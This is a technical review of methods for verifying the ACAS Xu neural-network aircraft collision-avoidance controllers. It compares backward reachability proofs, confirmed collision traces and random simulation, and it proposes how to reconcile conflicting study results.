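The first grid was coarse, with steps of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees. The controller receives the centre of a 500 ft square as the intruder's position, which can be up to 354 ft from the real one. That error can shift the angle to the intruder by up to about 2 degrees at 10,000 ft and about 20 degrees at 1,000 ft, so the rounding distorts the inputs most in the last seconds before a collision.

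### One second at a time

If the x-axis runs along the intruder's straight path, five numbers describe the geometry: two for the relative position, one for the ownship's heading and two for the speeds. The search starts with a small piece of the NMAC states and an assumption about which advisory the ownship was flying during the last second. It then goes as follows:

1. Move both aircraft back by one second, with the ownship turning as that advisory requires. This gives the set of predecessors.
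2. Find every grid cell that this set touches.
3. For each cell, run the network on the rounded inputs. The network depends on the advisory before that one, which is unknown, so try all five possibilities.
4. Keep the cells in which the network issues the assumed advisory. Discard the others, because an ownship there would have flown differently.
5. If a kept cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 ft, report a candidate collision. Otherwise, return to step 1 with what remains.

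A piece is safe when no predecessor remains on any branch. In an out-of-plane encounter, the search starts at τ = 0 and adds one second with each step back. The value of τ and the previous advisory together determine which network is used at each step.

Suppose the assumed last advisory is strong left, but the network issues strong right in every cell that the predecessor set touches, whichever advisory came before. Then no encounter can reach that piece by a strong left turn, and the search ends after one step.

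Often the network issues the required advisory in only some of the cells that the predecessor set touches. In an illustration by Bak and Tran, it does so in eight of nine cells, so the search continues with eight smaller sets. If it had done so in all nine, the search would have continued with the whole set.

The search uses the cells only to determine the advisory. It keeps only the part of the predecessor set inside each matching cell, which avoids the impossible paths through cells that weakened the HorizontalCAS analysis. The motion calculation adds no over-approximation either. With constant speeds and an exact turn rate, one second of flight multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, so the search can step backward by multiplying by the inverse. The 1.5-degree grid also matches the turn rates, since a weak turn shifts the heading by exactly one interval and a strong turn by exactly two.

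### Counting the pieces

To cover the full operating range, the search has to start from every NMAC state. The first grid divides these states as follows:

| Quantity | Division | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Relative position | Circle of radius 500 ft, covered with 500 ft squares | 4 |
| Ownship's speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s in steps of 100 | 11 |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s in steps of 100 | 12 |
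| Ownship's heading | 360 degrees in steps of 1.5 | 240 |
| Last advisory | Clear of conflict and four turns | 5 |
| Vertical motion | In-plane or out-of-plane | 2 |

4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200

The pieces are independent, so a computer can check many of them at the same time. But their number grows quickly as the grid gets finer. Halving the position step multiplies the number by four, halving the speed step multiplies it by four again because there are two speeds, and halving the heading step doubles it. Halving all three steps therefore gives 32 times as many pieces, or about 40 million.

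### What the two theorems guarantee

Bak and Tran prove that the method is sound. If the search returns "safe" for every piece, the quantized system has no NMAC from any start beyond 60,760 ft. If there were such an encounter, its last state would lie in one of the pieces, because the pieces cover all NMAC states. The state one second earlier would lie in the predecessor set, and the rounded inputs would produce the right advisory, so the search would keep it. The same holds for each earlier state back to the start, so the search would have reported a candidate instead of returning "safe".

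This certificate checks for NMACs only once a second and does not cover encounters in which the ownship first detects the intruder at close range, such as those that begin at 8,000 ft in Clavière and colleagues' study.

A candidate collision found by the search happens in the quantized system but may not happen with the original networks. To check, Bak and Tran replay the encounter without rounding, from a point in the middle of the candidate's starting set. If the replay ends in an NMAC, the collision is confirmed for the original networks. If it doesn't, they halve one of the three grid steps, taking each in turn, and search again. They can limit the finer search to regions where the coarser one found candidates, which avoids most of the 32-fold increase when the aim is only to find a collision.

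Their completeness theorem concerns this loop. Repeated refinement eventually ends in one of two ways, with a proof that the quantized system is safe or with a confirmed collision in the original one. The main case in the argument is a collision with some room around it, meaning that all starts within some small distance δ receive the same sequence of advisories and end in an NMAC. For those starts,

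final state = Aₙ … A₂A₁ × starting state

where each matrix A stands for one second of flight under one advisory. The combined matrix is invertible, so it turns the small ball of starts into an ellipsoid with some volume inside the NMAC region. A fine enough grid has a piece that fits inside this ellipsoid, and tracing that piece back leads to starts that collide under the original networks too.

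For a collision with no room around it, the halving still has to stop eventually, because computers store numbers with finite precision. Bak and Tran acknowledge that relying on this limit is less practical, because it could require splitting the state space down to the last digit of a 32-bit number.

The method is also "complete" in a weaker sense than the word may suggest. The loop stops as soon as the proof succeeds on some grid, but rounding inputs to that grid may remove a collision that the original networks have. So although a confirmed collision settles the question for the original networks, a proof applies only to a controller that actually rounds its inputs.

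### Four confirmed collisions

Bak and Tran print second-by-second traces of four encounters that end in an NMAC with the original networks. All four use the basic model of motion. The last column of the table, calculated from the printed starting values, shows how close the aircraft would have come if the ownship had never turned.

| Encounter | Ownship (ft/s) | Intruder (ft/s) | Time to NMAC | Separation at NMAC | Without any turn |
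|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail chase | 114 | 1,100 | 61 s | 254 ft | About 4,260 ft |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | 157 s | 471 ft | About 75 ft |
| Turn at the edge of the range | 140 | 1,113 | 58 s | 309 ft | About 490 ft |
| Fast ownship, out-of-plane | 964 | 1,198 | 75 s | 498.5 ft | About 56,000 ft when τ reaches zero |

In two of the four, the tail chase and the fast-ownship case, there would have been no NMAC if the ownship had ignored the networks.

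#### A turn back into the intruder's path

In the tail chase, the intruder starts 61,462 ft away, behind the ownship and slightly to the left. It flies almost ten times as fast, on a heading 17 degrees to the right of the ownship's. The ownship starts about 2,200 ft to the left of the intruder's line of flight, and its heading takes it about 33 ft farther from that line every second. Both aircraft are at the same altitude.

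| Time | Distance to intruder | Distance from intruder's line | What the ownship does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 61,462 ft | 2,180 ft | Flies straight, moving away from the line |
| 7 s | 54,540 ft | 2,420 ft | Begins a weak right turn |
| 18 s | 43,699 ft | 2,610 ft | Flies almost parallel to the intruder, still turning right |
| 54 s | 7,604 ft | 840 ft | Tightens to a strong right turn |
| 61 s | 254 ft | 130 ft | NMAC |

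For the first seven seconds, the networks advise clear of conflict, and the ownship would have been safe if they had kept doing so. When the aircraft are 54,540 ft apart, the networks switch to a weak right turn and advise it for 47 seconds. If the turn had stopped after about 11 seconds, the aircraft would have been flying parallel and the intruder would have passed safely, about 2,600 ft to one side. But the ownship keeps turning toward the intruder's path and reaches it just as the intruder arrives. By then it has turned 88.5 degrees, all to the right.

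Here the ownship did not need to escape, but the networks' advisories brought it back using its limited speed. In some other cases, the ownship failed to escape because it was slow.

#### An angle that jumps from one end of its range to the other

Bak and Tran also tried to prove safety against slow intruders without fixing the ownship's speed, and in doing so found the slow-intruder collision. The intruder flies at only 390 ft/s, but that is three and a half times the ownship's speed.

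The aircraft start on a collision course at equal altitude, with the intruder ahead and to the right. The networks advise clear of conflict for 55 seconds, even though the intruder comes within range after the first second. When the intruder is 35,437 ft away, they advise a weak left turn. The ownship follows this advice for 86 seconds and turns 129 degrees. By then it is flying in nearly the same direction as the intruder, which is 5,000 ft behind it.

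The networks take the angle to the intruder as a number between −180 and 180 degrees (−π and π radians). As the ownship turns left, the intruder's relative position passes directly behind the ownship's tail. In one second, the true angle changes by 1.3 degrees, but the input jumps from −179.3 to 179.4. At that moment the advisory changes from weak left to strong right, and sixteen seconds later the aircraft are 471 ft apart.

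The reversal from a weak left turn to a strong right turn was decisive. At that moment, the ownship was about 200 ft left of the intruder's line and turning away from it. By the same motion model, continuing the weak left turn would have put the aircraft about 700 ft apart as the intruder passed, but the strong right turn took the ownship across the line.

Bak and Tran call the jump a "strong candidate root cause", which seems about right. The timing fits, and the geometry barely changed between the two calls. But the angle also jumps from positive to negative in the other three traces without changing the advisory. In the tail chase this happens after 17 seconds, and the weak right turn continues. Even a perfect controller also has to switch between left and right when the intruder is directly behind, because the best turn depends on which side the intruder will pass. A simple test would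 be to run the network with the angle set to −180 and then to 180 degrees, with the other inputs unchanged. Both numbers describe the same intruder, so a different advisory would clearly be an error. Bak and Tran don't report such a test.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) suspect that the same jump causes errors in networks for HorizontalCAS. These networks typically misrepresented a larger share of the lookup table than networks for its vertical companion, which takes no angles as input. This evidence is indirect, and they point out that each vertical network also had about 75 times as much training data. In their final systems, the horizontal networks had the lower average error, 0.35 percent against 2.23 percent. They suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle, which change smoothly as the intruder passes behind the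 tail, but they leave this for future work.

#### A turn at the edge of the range and a fast ownship

In the third collision, the networks advise a weak right turn as soon as the intruder comes within 60,760 ft, but the aircraft still collide. Bak and Tran suggest either extending this range, which would probably require retraining the networks, or adding an explicit "do not turn" advisory.

The starting values suggest a simpler fault. When the networks first respond, the ownship is about 6,200 ft from the intruder's line and flying toward it. It must turn right through 111 degrees to become parallel to the line. A weak turn through that angle carries it about 7,300 ft toward the line, which takes it across. A strong right turn would have carried it only about 3,600 ft, leaving it about 2,600 ft short of the line. A left turn would also have worked. The ownship was slow, but at 59,661 ft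 there was still time for a different advisory, so the range was not the only problem.

The fast-ownship collision is the only one of the four in which the aircraft start at different altitudes. The intruder crosses from the left at almost a right angle, and τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, starts at 75 seconds. If the ownship had flown straight, the two would have passed about 4,700 ft apart after 39 seconds, while still separated in altitude, and would have been more than nine nautical miles apart when τ reached zero. The networks turn the ownship right through 115.5 degrees, which puts it on nearly the same course as the intruder. The intruder then closes in from behind, and when τ reaches zero the separation is only 1.5 ft inside the collision limit. Bak and Tran judge that the collision could still have been avoided if the networks had stopped advising a right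 turn for the last few seconds.

Anyone repeating this encounter should check which network runs at each second. In the printed trace, the networks change at τ = 70, 55, 35, 15, 7 and 3 seconds. This fits a rule that picks the nearest value of τ only if the sixth of the nine values is 50 seconds, but Sheikhi and Bak list it as 40. With 40, a different network would run for about ten of the 75 seconds, which could easily change the outcome of an encounter this close.

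### Where the proof succeeds

Many of the collisions involve a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for fast ownships only. At a given turn rate, a faster ownship moves proportionally farther to the side. Thirty seconds of weak turning moves it about 1,100 ft sideways at 100 ft/s and about 11,000 ft at 1,000 ft/s.

They restricted the ownship to 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s and left everything else free, including the full range of intruder speeds. With steps of 250 ft, 50 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, the NMAC circle takes 16 squares, the ownship's speed 4 intervals and the intruder's speed 24. The number of pieces is then

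16 × 4 × 24 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 3,686,400

The search returned "safe" for every piece in about 32 minutes. The slowest piece took 63 seconds, but the average was about a fifteenth of a second of processor time, so most branches must have ended quickly. A full proof failed because the networks allow collisions. Computing power was not the main obstacle, since covering the whole operating range on the same grid would take about 20 million pieces, only five and a half times as many as this search used.

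The proof failed just below the certified region, between 950 and 1,000 ft/s. Refining the grid led to the fast-ownship collision at 964 ft/s described above. Only out-of-plane encounters caused the failure, and the quantized system was still safe for in-plane encounters in that speed range.

The certificate covers every direction and every intruder speed, so it is much broader than the forward certificates for these networks, but it has less practical value than that breadth suggests. Christensen and colleagues note that the ACAS Xu standards assume ground speeds of at most 600 knots, or about 1,013 ft/s. Almost all of the certified range lies above this limit, at speeds an unmanned aircraft following the standards would never fly.

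A second proof covers more ordinary speeds, with the ownship at exactly 200 ft/s and the intruder at exactly 185 ft/s, the speeds used for HorizontalCAS. The quantized system passed all 38,400 checks in 60.6 seconds. The ownship is the faster aircraft here, unlike in the four collisions above.

Both proofs apply only to the system that rounds its inputs. On the 250 ft grid, the networks receive a position up to 177 ft from the true one, and the original networks might give a different advisory at the true position. When a search finds no candidate, there is nothing to replay, so replay cannot check whether the proofs hold without rounding.

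An aircraft manufacturer could close this gap by adding the rounding to the real controller. Bak and Tran suggest this as a route to certification, since a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table that an analyst can check entry by entry. They expect a small loss of performance but do not measure it. The network would still save storage, because a full table on this grid would have more than 20 billion entries for each of the 45 networks, compared with 120 million states in the whole ACAS Xu horizontal table.

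### Rounding, repair and later studies

Bak has continued to develop the idea in a project that the US National Science Foundation is funding from August 2023 to July 2028. The project's abstract, *CAREER*, proposes replacing a neural network with an approximation that performs about as well and is easier to verify. Bak's 2024 poster, also titled *CAREER*, describes the approach as rounding the inputs and then running the network on large batches of them, and uses two of the ACAS Xu collisions as examples. One open problem on the poster is how to represent sets that are not convex, meaning sets with dents or gaps. The present search has to split such a set into several convex parts and run a separate backward search for each.

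The goal in the poster is limited to controllers with few inputs. Sheikhi and Bak also caution that rounding may not apply to systems with more inputs, since each extra input multiplies the number of cells. The collision-avoidance networks are well suited to the method because they have only five inputs each.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center reached a similar design by a different approach. Their design, called a safety net, combines neural networks with a small lookup table that stores the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the system rounds the current state to the nearest grid point and checks the table. If that state isn't listed, it runs the network. For HorizontalCAS, with both aircraft at 200 ft/s, the networks and table together take up 4.76 MiB.

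The result is guaranteed to match the original lookup table at every grid point, which is a different guarantee from the one backward reachability gives. If the original table would let two aircraft collide, a safety net that copies it perfectly will too. The grid is also coarse, with 41 values for each angle, about one every nine degrees. The original system interpolates between grid points, while the safety net jumps from one to the next, so the two can lead to different flight paths even though they match at every grid point. A backward search could test whether any of those paths leads to an NMAC without further changes to the safety net, because it already rounds its inputs.

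*A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) cites Bak and Tran's study under an earlier title, "Closed-loop ACAS Xu NNCS is unsafe" (NNCS stands for neural network control system), so readers may find the method under either title.

Of the 45 networks, 34 violate φ2, the second of the ten open-loop (single-call) properties in *Reluplex*. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) repairs these 34. The original training data were unavailable, so the researchers sampled new inputs and used the original networks' scores as targets. They then checked how closely the repaired networks matched the originals elsewhere. Training toward the original scores preserves whatever the originals did in the encounters above, including the turn in the tail chase. The repair would not be expected to remove the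 four collisions anyway, because φ2 concerns intruders much slower than the ownship, and the intruder is faster in all four.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) still uses single calls to the networks as a test case. It calculates bounds on the probability that a random input violates a property it calls P2. P2 requires that clear of conflict not get the best score, whereas φ2 in *Reluplex* requires that it not get the worst. A network can satisfy one and violate the other, so results for "the second property" are comparable only if the studies define it the same way.

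## Comparing the two sets of findings under the same assumptions

Most simulation studies of the 45 networks use different assumptions from the reachability studies, so a difference in results could come from either the method or the assumptions. Bak and Tran made the one comparison that avoids this problem. They searched backward from collisions and also ran random simulations, using the same networks, straight-flying intruder, and perfect sensors and turns for both.

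### 300 million random encounters

For each run, Bak and Tran drew the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and both aircraft's speeds, uniformly from their permitted ranges. They simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million, the number they cite for the developers' own simulations. They ran 100 batches in-plane and 100 out-of-plane, or 150 million runs of each kind.

The intruder started between 60,760 and 63,160 ft away. That band is 2,400 ft wide, the most two aircraft can close in one second. Neither aircraft turns beyond 60,760 ft, so an encounter that begins farther out passes through the band before the networks first respond. The four collisions that Bak and Tran traced with the backward search all start in this band, so random sampling could have drawn any of them. In the out-of-plane runs, τ started between 25 and 160 seconds. Two aircraft need at least 25 seconds to meet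 from that distance, and the longest of the four traces lasts nearly 160 seconds.

The in-plane batches averaged 17.07 collisions each, or about 1,707 in total. The out-of-plane batches averaged 0.07, or about seven in total. The in-plane rate of 11.4 collisions per million runs has a sampling error of about 2.4 percent. The out-of-plane rate is much less certain because it is based on only seven collisions, and the expected number could be anywhere from about 3 to 14.

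The in-plane rate of 11.4 per million is consistent with T8, the benchmark in which Sheikhi and Bak drew every variable at random and found 8 collisions in a million runs. At the in-plane rate, a million runs would produce 8 or fewer collisions about one time in five.

In-plane collisions were about 240 times as common as out-of-plane ones, but this doesn't mean that the out-of-plane networks are safer. In-plane aircraft can collide at any moment, while out-of-plane aircraft have to be within 500 ft of each other when τ reaches zero. If τ starts anywhere in a range of 135 seconds, a close pass has roughly a 1 in 135 chance of happening in that second. That alone would reduce the 1,707 in-plane collisions to about 13, and the difference between 13 and the 7 out-of-plane collisions could be chance.

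### Agreement and disagreement by speed

Bak and Tran report that in the in-plane collisions, the ownship averaged 133 ft/s and the intruder 998 ft/s. Yet they write that these collisions mostly involved a slow intruder and a fast ownship. Their sentence probably swaps the two aircraft, since elsewhere in the paper they also describe many collisions as having a slow ownship and a fast intruder.

The table compares the two methods using the speeds that Bak and Tran report. "Certified" refers to the quantized system, which rounds its inputs to a grid.

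| Speeds (ft/s) | Encounters | Random simulation | Backward reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownship up to 452, intruder 928 or more | In-plane | About 1,707 collisions | Confirmed collisions, including ownships at 114 and 140 |
| Intruder below 928 | In-plane | None reported | Confirmed collision at 390 |
| Ownship 452 to 950 | In-plane | None | Collision at 882 |
| Ownship 950 to 1,000 | In-plane | None | Certified |
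| Ownship up to 343 | Out-of-plane | About 7 collisions | No example published |
| Ownship 343 to 1,000 | Out-of-plane | None | Confirmed collision at 964 |
| Ownship 1,000 to 1,200 | Both | None | Certified |
| Ownship 200, intruder 185 | Both | None reported near these speeds | Certified |

Both methods find in-plane collisions when a slow ownship meets a fast intruder. In the simulated collisions, the ownship's speed averaged 133 ft/s with a standard deviation of 43 ft/s, so it must have been below 200 ft/s in at least 70 percent of them. Only 9 percent of the random draws had an ownship that slow.

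Collisions were rare enough at higher ownship speeds that the simulations found none, but the backward search shows that they can happen. None of the about 95 million in-plane runs with an ownship above 500 ft/s ended in a collision, so with 95 percent confidence, the chance of a collision in such a run is below about one in 32 million. The collision at 882 ft/s is compatible with that bound. It is less well documented than the one at 964 ft/s, because Bak and Tran print no trace for it and don't say explicitly that they replayed it without rounding.

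The certificate applies only to the quantized system, so for ownship speeds above 1,000 ft/s the simulations add evidence about the original networks. About 27 million runs in each altitude case had an ownship this fast, and none ended in a collision. Frequent failures of the original networks at these speeds are therefore very unlikely, but rare ones are still possible.

### The slowest intruder

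The 928 ft/s limit in the table is doubtful. Bak and Tran give 927.6 ft/s as the lowest intruder speed in any of the in-plane collisions that simulation found. They also give an average of 997.8 and a standard deviation of 147.5, and these three figures can't all describe the same collisions. For values between a minimum m and a maximum M with average μ, the standard deviation σ satisfies

σ² ≤ (M − μ)(μ − m)

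The highest permitted intruder speed is 1,200 ft/s. With m = 927.6, the right-hand side is about 14,200, so the standard deviation can be at most 119. For it to reach 147.5, at least one colliding intruder must have flown at 890 ft/s or slower.

One possible explanation is that 927.6 is the lowest batch average. Averages of about 17 collisions each would vary by roughly 36 ft/s around 998. The lowest of 100 such averages would typically be near 910.

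Benchmark T3 also casts doubt on the limit. Sheikhi and Bak fixed the intruder's speed at 695 ft/s, far below 928 ft/s, and the ownship's at 109 ft/s, and randomized only the intruder's heading. A million in-plane runs produced 2,258 collisions, more than Bak and Tran found in 150 million.

Uniform sampling should have found some collisions at speeds similar to T3's. In about 200,000 of Bak and Tran's in-plane runs, the intruder's speed would have been within 50 ft/s of T3's intruder speed and the ownship's speed below 118 ft/s. With no collision avoidance, about 500 of these runs would have ended in a collision. If the networks had failed to prevent even 1 percent of those 500, the simulations would have recorded about five collisions. Either the 928 ft/s minimum is wrong, or T3's starting position belongs to an unusually small dangerous region. The gap between 928 and 390 ft/s is therefore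 poor evidence of how much simulation misses.

### The 60.6-second proof

The backward proof with the ownship at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s took only 60.6 seconds. With both speeds fixed, there are few pieces to check:

16 position squares × 240 headings × 5 last advisories × 2 altitude cases = 38,400

Bak and Tran compare this 60.6 seconds with the 227 CPU-hours for HorizontalCAS at the same speeds, but the 60.6 seconds is elapsed time on a server with 128 virtual processors, which is up to 2.2 CPU-hours. The backward search therefore used about 100 times less processor time, not 13,000 times less, as a direct comparison of the two figures would imply. It also solved an easier problem, because it runs the network once per grid cell, while *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* had to account for every input within each cell. That paper's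 proof therefore covers networks that don't round their inputs.

Random simulation is only a weak check on this proof. About 45,000 of the 150 million in-plane runs would have had both speeds within 10 ft/s of these values. Without any turns, about 115 of those would have come within 500 ft. If the networks had failed in a tenth of these cases, about a dozen collisions would have occurred, but Bak and Tran report none near these speeds. A failure in one case out of 115 could easily have gone unnoticed. They don't report intruder speeds for the out-of-plane collisions.

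### Focused sampling

Bak and Tran conclude that simulation would have difficulty finding the extreme speeds that their method found. This is fair for uniform sampling, but the comparison favours their backward search because they had focused it on extreme speeds. They focused it on ownships between 950 and 1,000 ft/s when it found the collision at 964 ft/s, and on slow intruders when it found the one at 390 ft/s.

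The random simulations had no such focus. Only about 4.5 percent of them, or 6.8 million out-of-plane runs, had an ownship speed between 950 and 1,000 ft/s. Using all 150 million runs in that band would have searched it 22 times as densely, but might still have missed the dangerous region, which could also be small in the other variables.

The benefit grows quickly when a tester fixes several variables. Suppose a dangerous region covers 1 percent of the range of each of the five variables that describe an in-plane start. A uniform draw lands in it with probability

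0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

so 150 million runs would have a 98.5 percent chance of missing it. If the tester fixes both speeds at values inside the region, the probability rises to one in a million, and the same number of runs would find about 150 collisions. If only the heading is random, one run in 100 ends in a collision.

T3 shows this effect in the real networks. Its collision rate is about 200 times the rate under uniform sampling, even though its intruder is slower than most of those in Bak and Tran's simulated collisions. Simulation can therefore find collisions at less typical speeds if it starts from the right geometry, but that geometry is hard to find. If Sheikhi and Bak took T3's fixed values from a known collision, the computation used to find that collision should count as part of the search.

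Without such knowledge, a tester would gain little by dividing the speeds into equal bands and running the same number of simulations in each, because uniform sampling already spreads its runs evenly across the bands. To do better, the tester has to use early results to decide which bands should get more runs.

T2 could provide more direct evidence about extreme speeds. It fixes the geometry and draws both speeds at random, and it produced 5,963 in-plane collisions in a million runs. Sheikhi and Bak don't report the speeds at which these occurred. Repeating the test and listing those speeds would show how extreme they can be while simulation still finds collisions from a suitable starting geometry.

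### What guided search could add

Adaptive stress testing uses near misses, which random simulation ignores, by including the miss distance in its reward. Lee and colleagues say that this can greatly speed up the search.

For out-of-plane encounters, a natural measure is the horizontal separation when τ reaches zero. A tester looking for collisions between 950 and 1,000 ft/s could first collect the runs that end with the aircraft within 2,000 ft of each other, which covers 16 times the area of the NMAC circle, and then sample more densely around their starting states. The 964 ft/s collision would be a good test of this approach because the aircraft end up barely inside the 500 ft limit, so nearby starts may well end just outside it. But if a small change in the start reverses an early turn, the near misses could lead the search away from the collision.

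Focused sampling can still give an estimate of the collision rate. If a tester samples one speed band 22 times as densely as uniform sampling would, each collision found there counts as 1/22 of a collision in the overall estimate. The cross-entropy method automates this by repeatedly shifting the sampling toward the runs that came closest to failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Lopez, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2020) compared it with plain random simulation and adaptive stress testing on software that predicts an aircraft's flight path. Adaptive stress testing found the most failures, and those failures were more likely to occur, but that software is very different from the 45 networks.

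There is some evidence that guidance helps with the 45 networks themselves. In the replication by Mazouni and colleagues, both fuzzers found more failures than random testing with 5,000 tests each. But their starting states were probably much more dangerous than Bak and Tran's. They say the hardest of their seven tasks by far is a lunar landing in which about 0.5 percent of starts fail, which implies a higher failure rate for ACAS Xu. With Bak and Tran's sampling, 5,000 in-plane runs would average 0.06 collisions, too few to compare methods. Pang and colleagues, who developed the original fuzzer, report almost no failures among their random starts, so the failure rates in the two fuzzing studies also seem to differ.

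Another option is to guide the search toward states it hasn't visited yet. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Coverage Explorer*, tested this on the closed-loop ACAS Xu networks by steering the intruder. They scored each method by the states it reached, giving less credit for a state close to one already visited. All methods had the same number of tests and time per test. Over ten repetitions, the guided method averaged about 5,500 and random testing about 2,300.

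A falsification tool, which searches for violations of a stated requirement, scored only 64. Its requirement was about the ownship leaving its starting point, so the low score doesn't mean the tool would be bad at finding collisions. The study doesn't count collisions for any of the methods. Wide coverage would help find collisions at extreme speeds only if trying different speeds raised the score.

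### A comparison at equal cost

The published figures aren't enough to tell which method finds collisions with less computing time. Bak and Tran say the backward search usually found its first collision in under a minute, but they don't report how long the 300 million simulations took or how long it took to refine the grid for the extreme cases.

Random simulation found one in-plane collision per 88,000 runs. The timings that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues published for their forward analysis imply about 2,900 simulations per second, though on different hardware and with one decision every two seconds. At that speed, random simulation would need very roughly half a minute on average to find a first in-plane collision and about two hours to find a first out-of-plane collision. It may therefore find the most common in-plane collisions as fast as the backward search does. The backward search's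 clearer advantages are that it can find rare cases and prove safety for the quantized system.

In a fair test, every method would search the same speed range for the same goal, such as a first collision confirmed with the original networks. The budget would be measured in processor time, including time spent on grid refinement, failed proof attempts and guidance. Guidance can be slow. In the replication by Mazouni and colleagues, the full version of MDPFuzz spent more time assessing novelty on ACAS Xu than simulating encounters. Even random testing was slower than expected, because generating new starting states took longer than making small changes to existing ones.

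Each method would also need to be repeated several times. A random search that takes 88,000 runs on average would finish within 4,500 runs about 5 percent of the time and need more than 263,000 about as often. Luck also affects the backward search, whose running time varies with the order in which it checks the pieces.

The annual competition for neural network verification tools already uses fixed time limits. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 open-loop checks, with four properties tested on all 45 networks and six on one network each. Each check is limited to 116 seconds, so the whole set takes at most six hours.

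A closed-loop version could divide both speeds into bands of 100 ft/s. Eleven bands for the ownship, 12 for the intruder and two altitude cases would give 264 tasks. At 116 seconds each, they would take at most eight and a half hours per method. For each task, a method would have to return a confirmed collision, a proof of safety or no answer. Proofs for the quantized system would be counted separately from proofs for the original networks.

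## Judging apparent conflicts between studies with different assumptions

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues certified ten encounters for the 45 networks, while Bak and Tran found encounters in which the same networks steer the ownship into an NMAC. These results seem to contradict each other when quoted without their conditions.

A certificate and a confirmed collision conflict only if the collision occurs under conditions the certificate covers. The other two verdicts, "no collision found" and "possibly unsafe", are compatible with either a certificate or a confirmed collision.

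### Six things to compare, in order

1. **Controller.** Do both studies run the same networks, with the same rounding of inputs, the same corrections to the scores and the same rule for choosing a network? A certificate for HorizontalCAS or for the quantized system does not cover the original 45 networks.
2. **Starting set.** Does the collision start inside the certified set, or pass through it later? The networks avoid a head-on intruder from 120,000 ft at one pair of speeds, but no controller with a one-second delay can avoid one first seen at 8,000 ft at another pair.
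3. **Intruder behaviour.** Does the intruder fly straight, turn at random or pursue the ownship?
4. **Noise.** Are the sensors exact, and does the ownship turn at exactly the advised rate?
5. **Control period.** How often do the networks run, and how soon does an advisory take effect?
6. **Collision check.** What separation counts as an NMAC, and at which moments does the analysis check for it?

The first two checks come first because they resolve most apparent conflicts. If two studies tested different controllers, their results can't contradict each other. The last two checks cover details that are easy to miss in a methods section, and they matter most when the studies match in every other respect.

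Studies with different assumptions can still conflict, because a certificate with broad assumptions also covers narrower cases. The certificate for the retrained HorizontalCAS networks covers intruders that turn at up to 0.2 degrees per second. This includes intruders that fly straight, so a collision with one could refute the certificate. A certificate for straight flight excludes turning intruders, so a collision with one would not refute it.

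If a collision passes all six checks and still falls inside the certified set, one of the two results is wrong. The software is a likely source of the error, since the two tools that certified the ten encounters simulated noticeably different flight paths in two of them.

### Ten certificates and four collisions

The table lists the ten certified encounters alongside the four collisions whose traces Bak and Tran published. For the certified encounters, the distance and direction are given for the centre of the starting area, which extends 5,000 ft to either side and 200 ft forward and back. Both angles are measured from the ownship's heading.

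| Encounter | Distance (ft) | Direction of intruder | Intruder's heading | Ownship / intruder (ft/s) | Networks run every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified* | | | | | |
| Left abeam | 43,736 | 90° left | 25° right | 955 / 1,050 | 2 s |
| Right abeam | 43,736 | 90° right | 36° left | 609 / 750 | 2 s |
| Right isosceles | 87,472 | 68° right | 45° left | 1,146 / 1,145 | 2 s |
| Left gaining | 43,736 | 135° left | 31° right | 205 / 600 | 2 s |
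| Right gaining | 43,736 | 135° right | 21° left | 100 / 200 | 2 s |
| Left closing | 43,736 | 45° left | 14° right | 362 / 300 | 2 s |
| Right closing | 43,736 | 45° right | 43° left | 636 / 450 | 2 s |
| Intruder tail chase | 43,736 | Behind | Same | 463 / 900 | 2 s |
| Ownship tail chase | 43,736 | Ahead | Same | 497 / 60 | 2 s |
| Head-on | 120,000 | Ahead | Opposite | 600 / 600 | 2 s |
| *Confirmed collision* | | | | | |
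| Tail chase | 61,462 | 165° left | 17° right | 114 / 1,100 | 1 s |
| Slow intruder | 60,960 | 43° right | 126° left | 111 / 390 | 1 s |
| Turn at the edge of the range | 62,001 | 63° left | 111° right | 140 / 1,113 | 1 s |
| Fast ownship, out-of-plane | 61,019 | 46° left | 91° right | 964 / 1,198 | 1 s |

The first check shows that the fast-ownship collision does not conflict with the certificates. Its ownship speed is within 10 ft/s of the speed in the left abeam case, but the aircraft start at different altitudes. The certificates cover only the five networks for τ = 0, and in this collision none of them runs until τ reaches zero, by which time the NMAC has already happened.

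The other three collisions do use the same five networks, so we have to compare the starting sets. Each certificate holds for one exact pair of speeds, and none of the three collisions has a matching pair. The nearest is probably the slow-intruder collision. Its ownship is only 11 ft/s faster than the ownship in the right gaining case, but its intruder is almost twice as fast as the intruder in that case. Speeds stay constant during an encounter, so these collisions can't enter a certified set later either.

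Comparing the starting distances alone would not have shown this, because eight of the ten certified encounters begin at 43,736 ft, well inside the networks' range, and an intruder that starts at 61,000 ft passes through that distance as it approaches.

The tail-chase collision comes very close to a certified encounter. After 18 seconds, the intruder is about 43,640 ft behind the ownship and 2,200 ft to the right. That position is inside the certified starting area for the intruder tail chase, and the two headings differ by only half a degree. Someone who compared only the positions would conclude that a certified start leads to an NMAC 43 seconds later.

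The speeds explain the different outcomes. In the certified case, the ownship flies four times as fast as in the collision, so it can move sideways much farther. The intruder gains on it at about 437 ft/s, so the networks have about 100 seconds to act. In the collision, the intruder gains at about 986 ft/s and reaches the ownship in only 44 seconds. The ownship is also already in a weak right turn in the collision case, so a different network chooses its next advisory.

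This near-match would make a good test of the verification tools. An analyst could give nnenum the position, heading, speeds and previous advisory from the 18th second of the collision and let the networks run once per second. If nnenum returned "safe", either the tool or its model of the encounter would contain an error.

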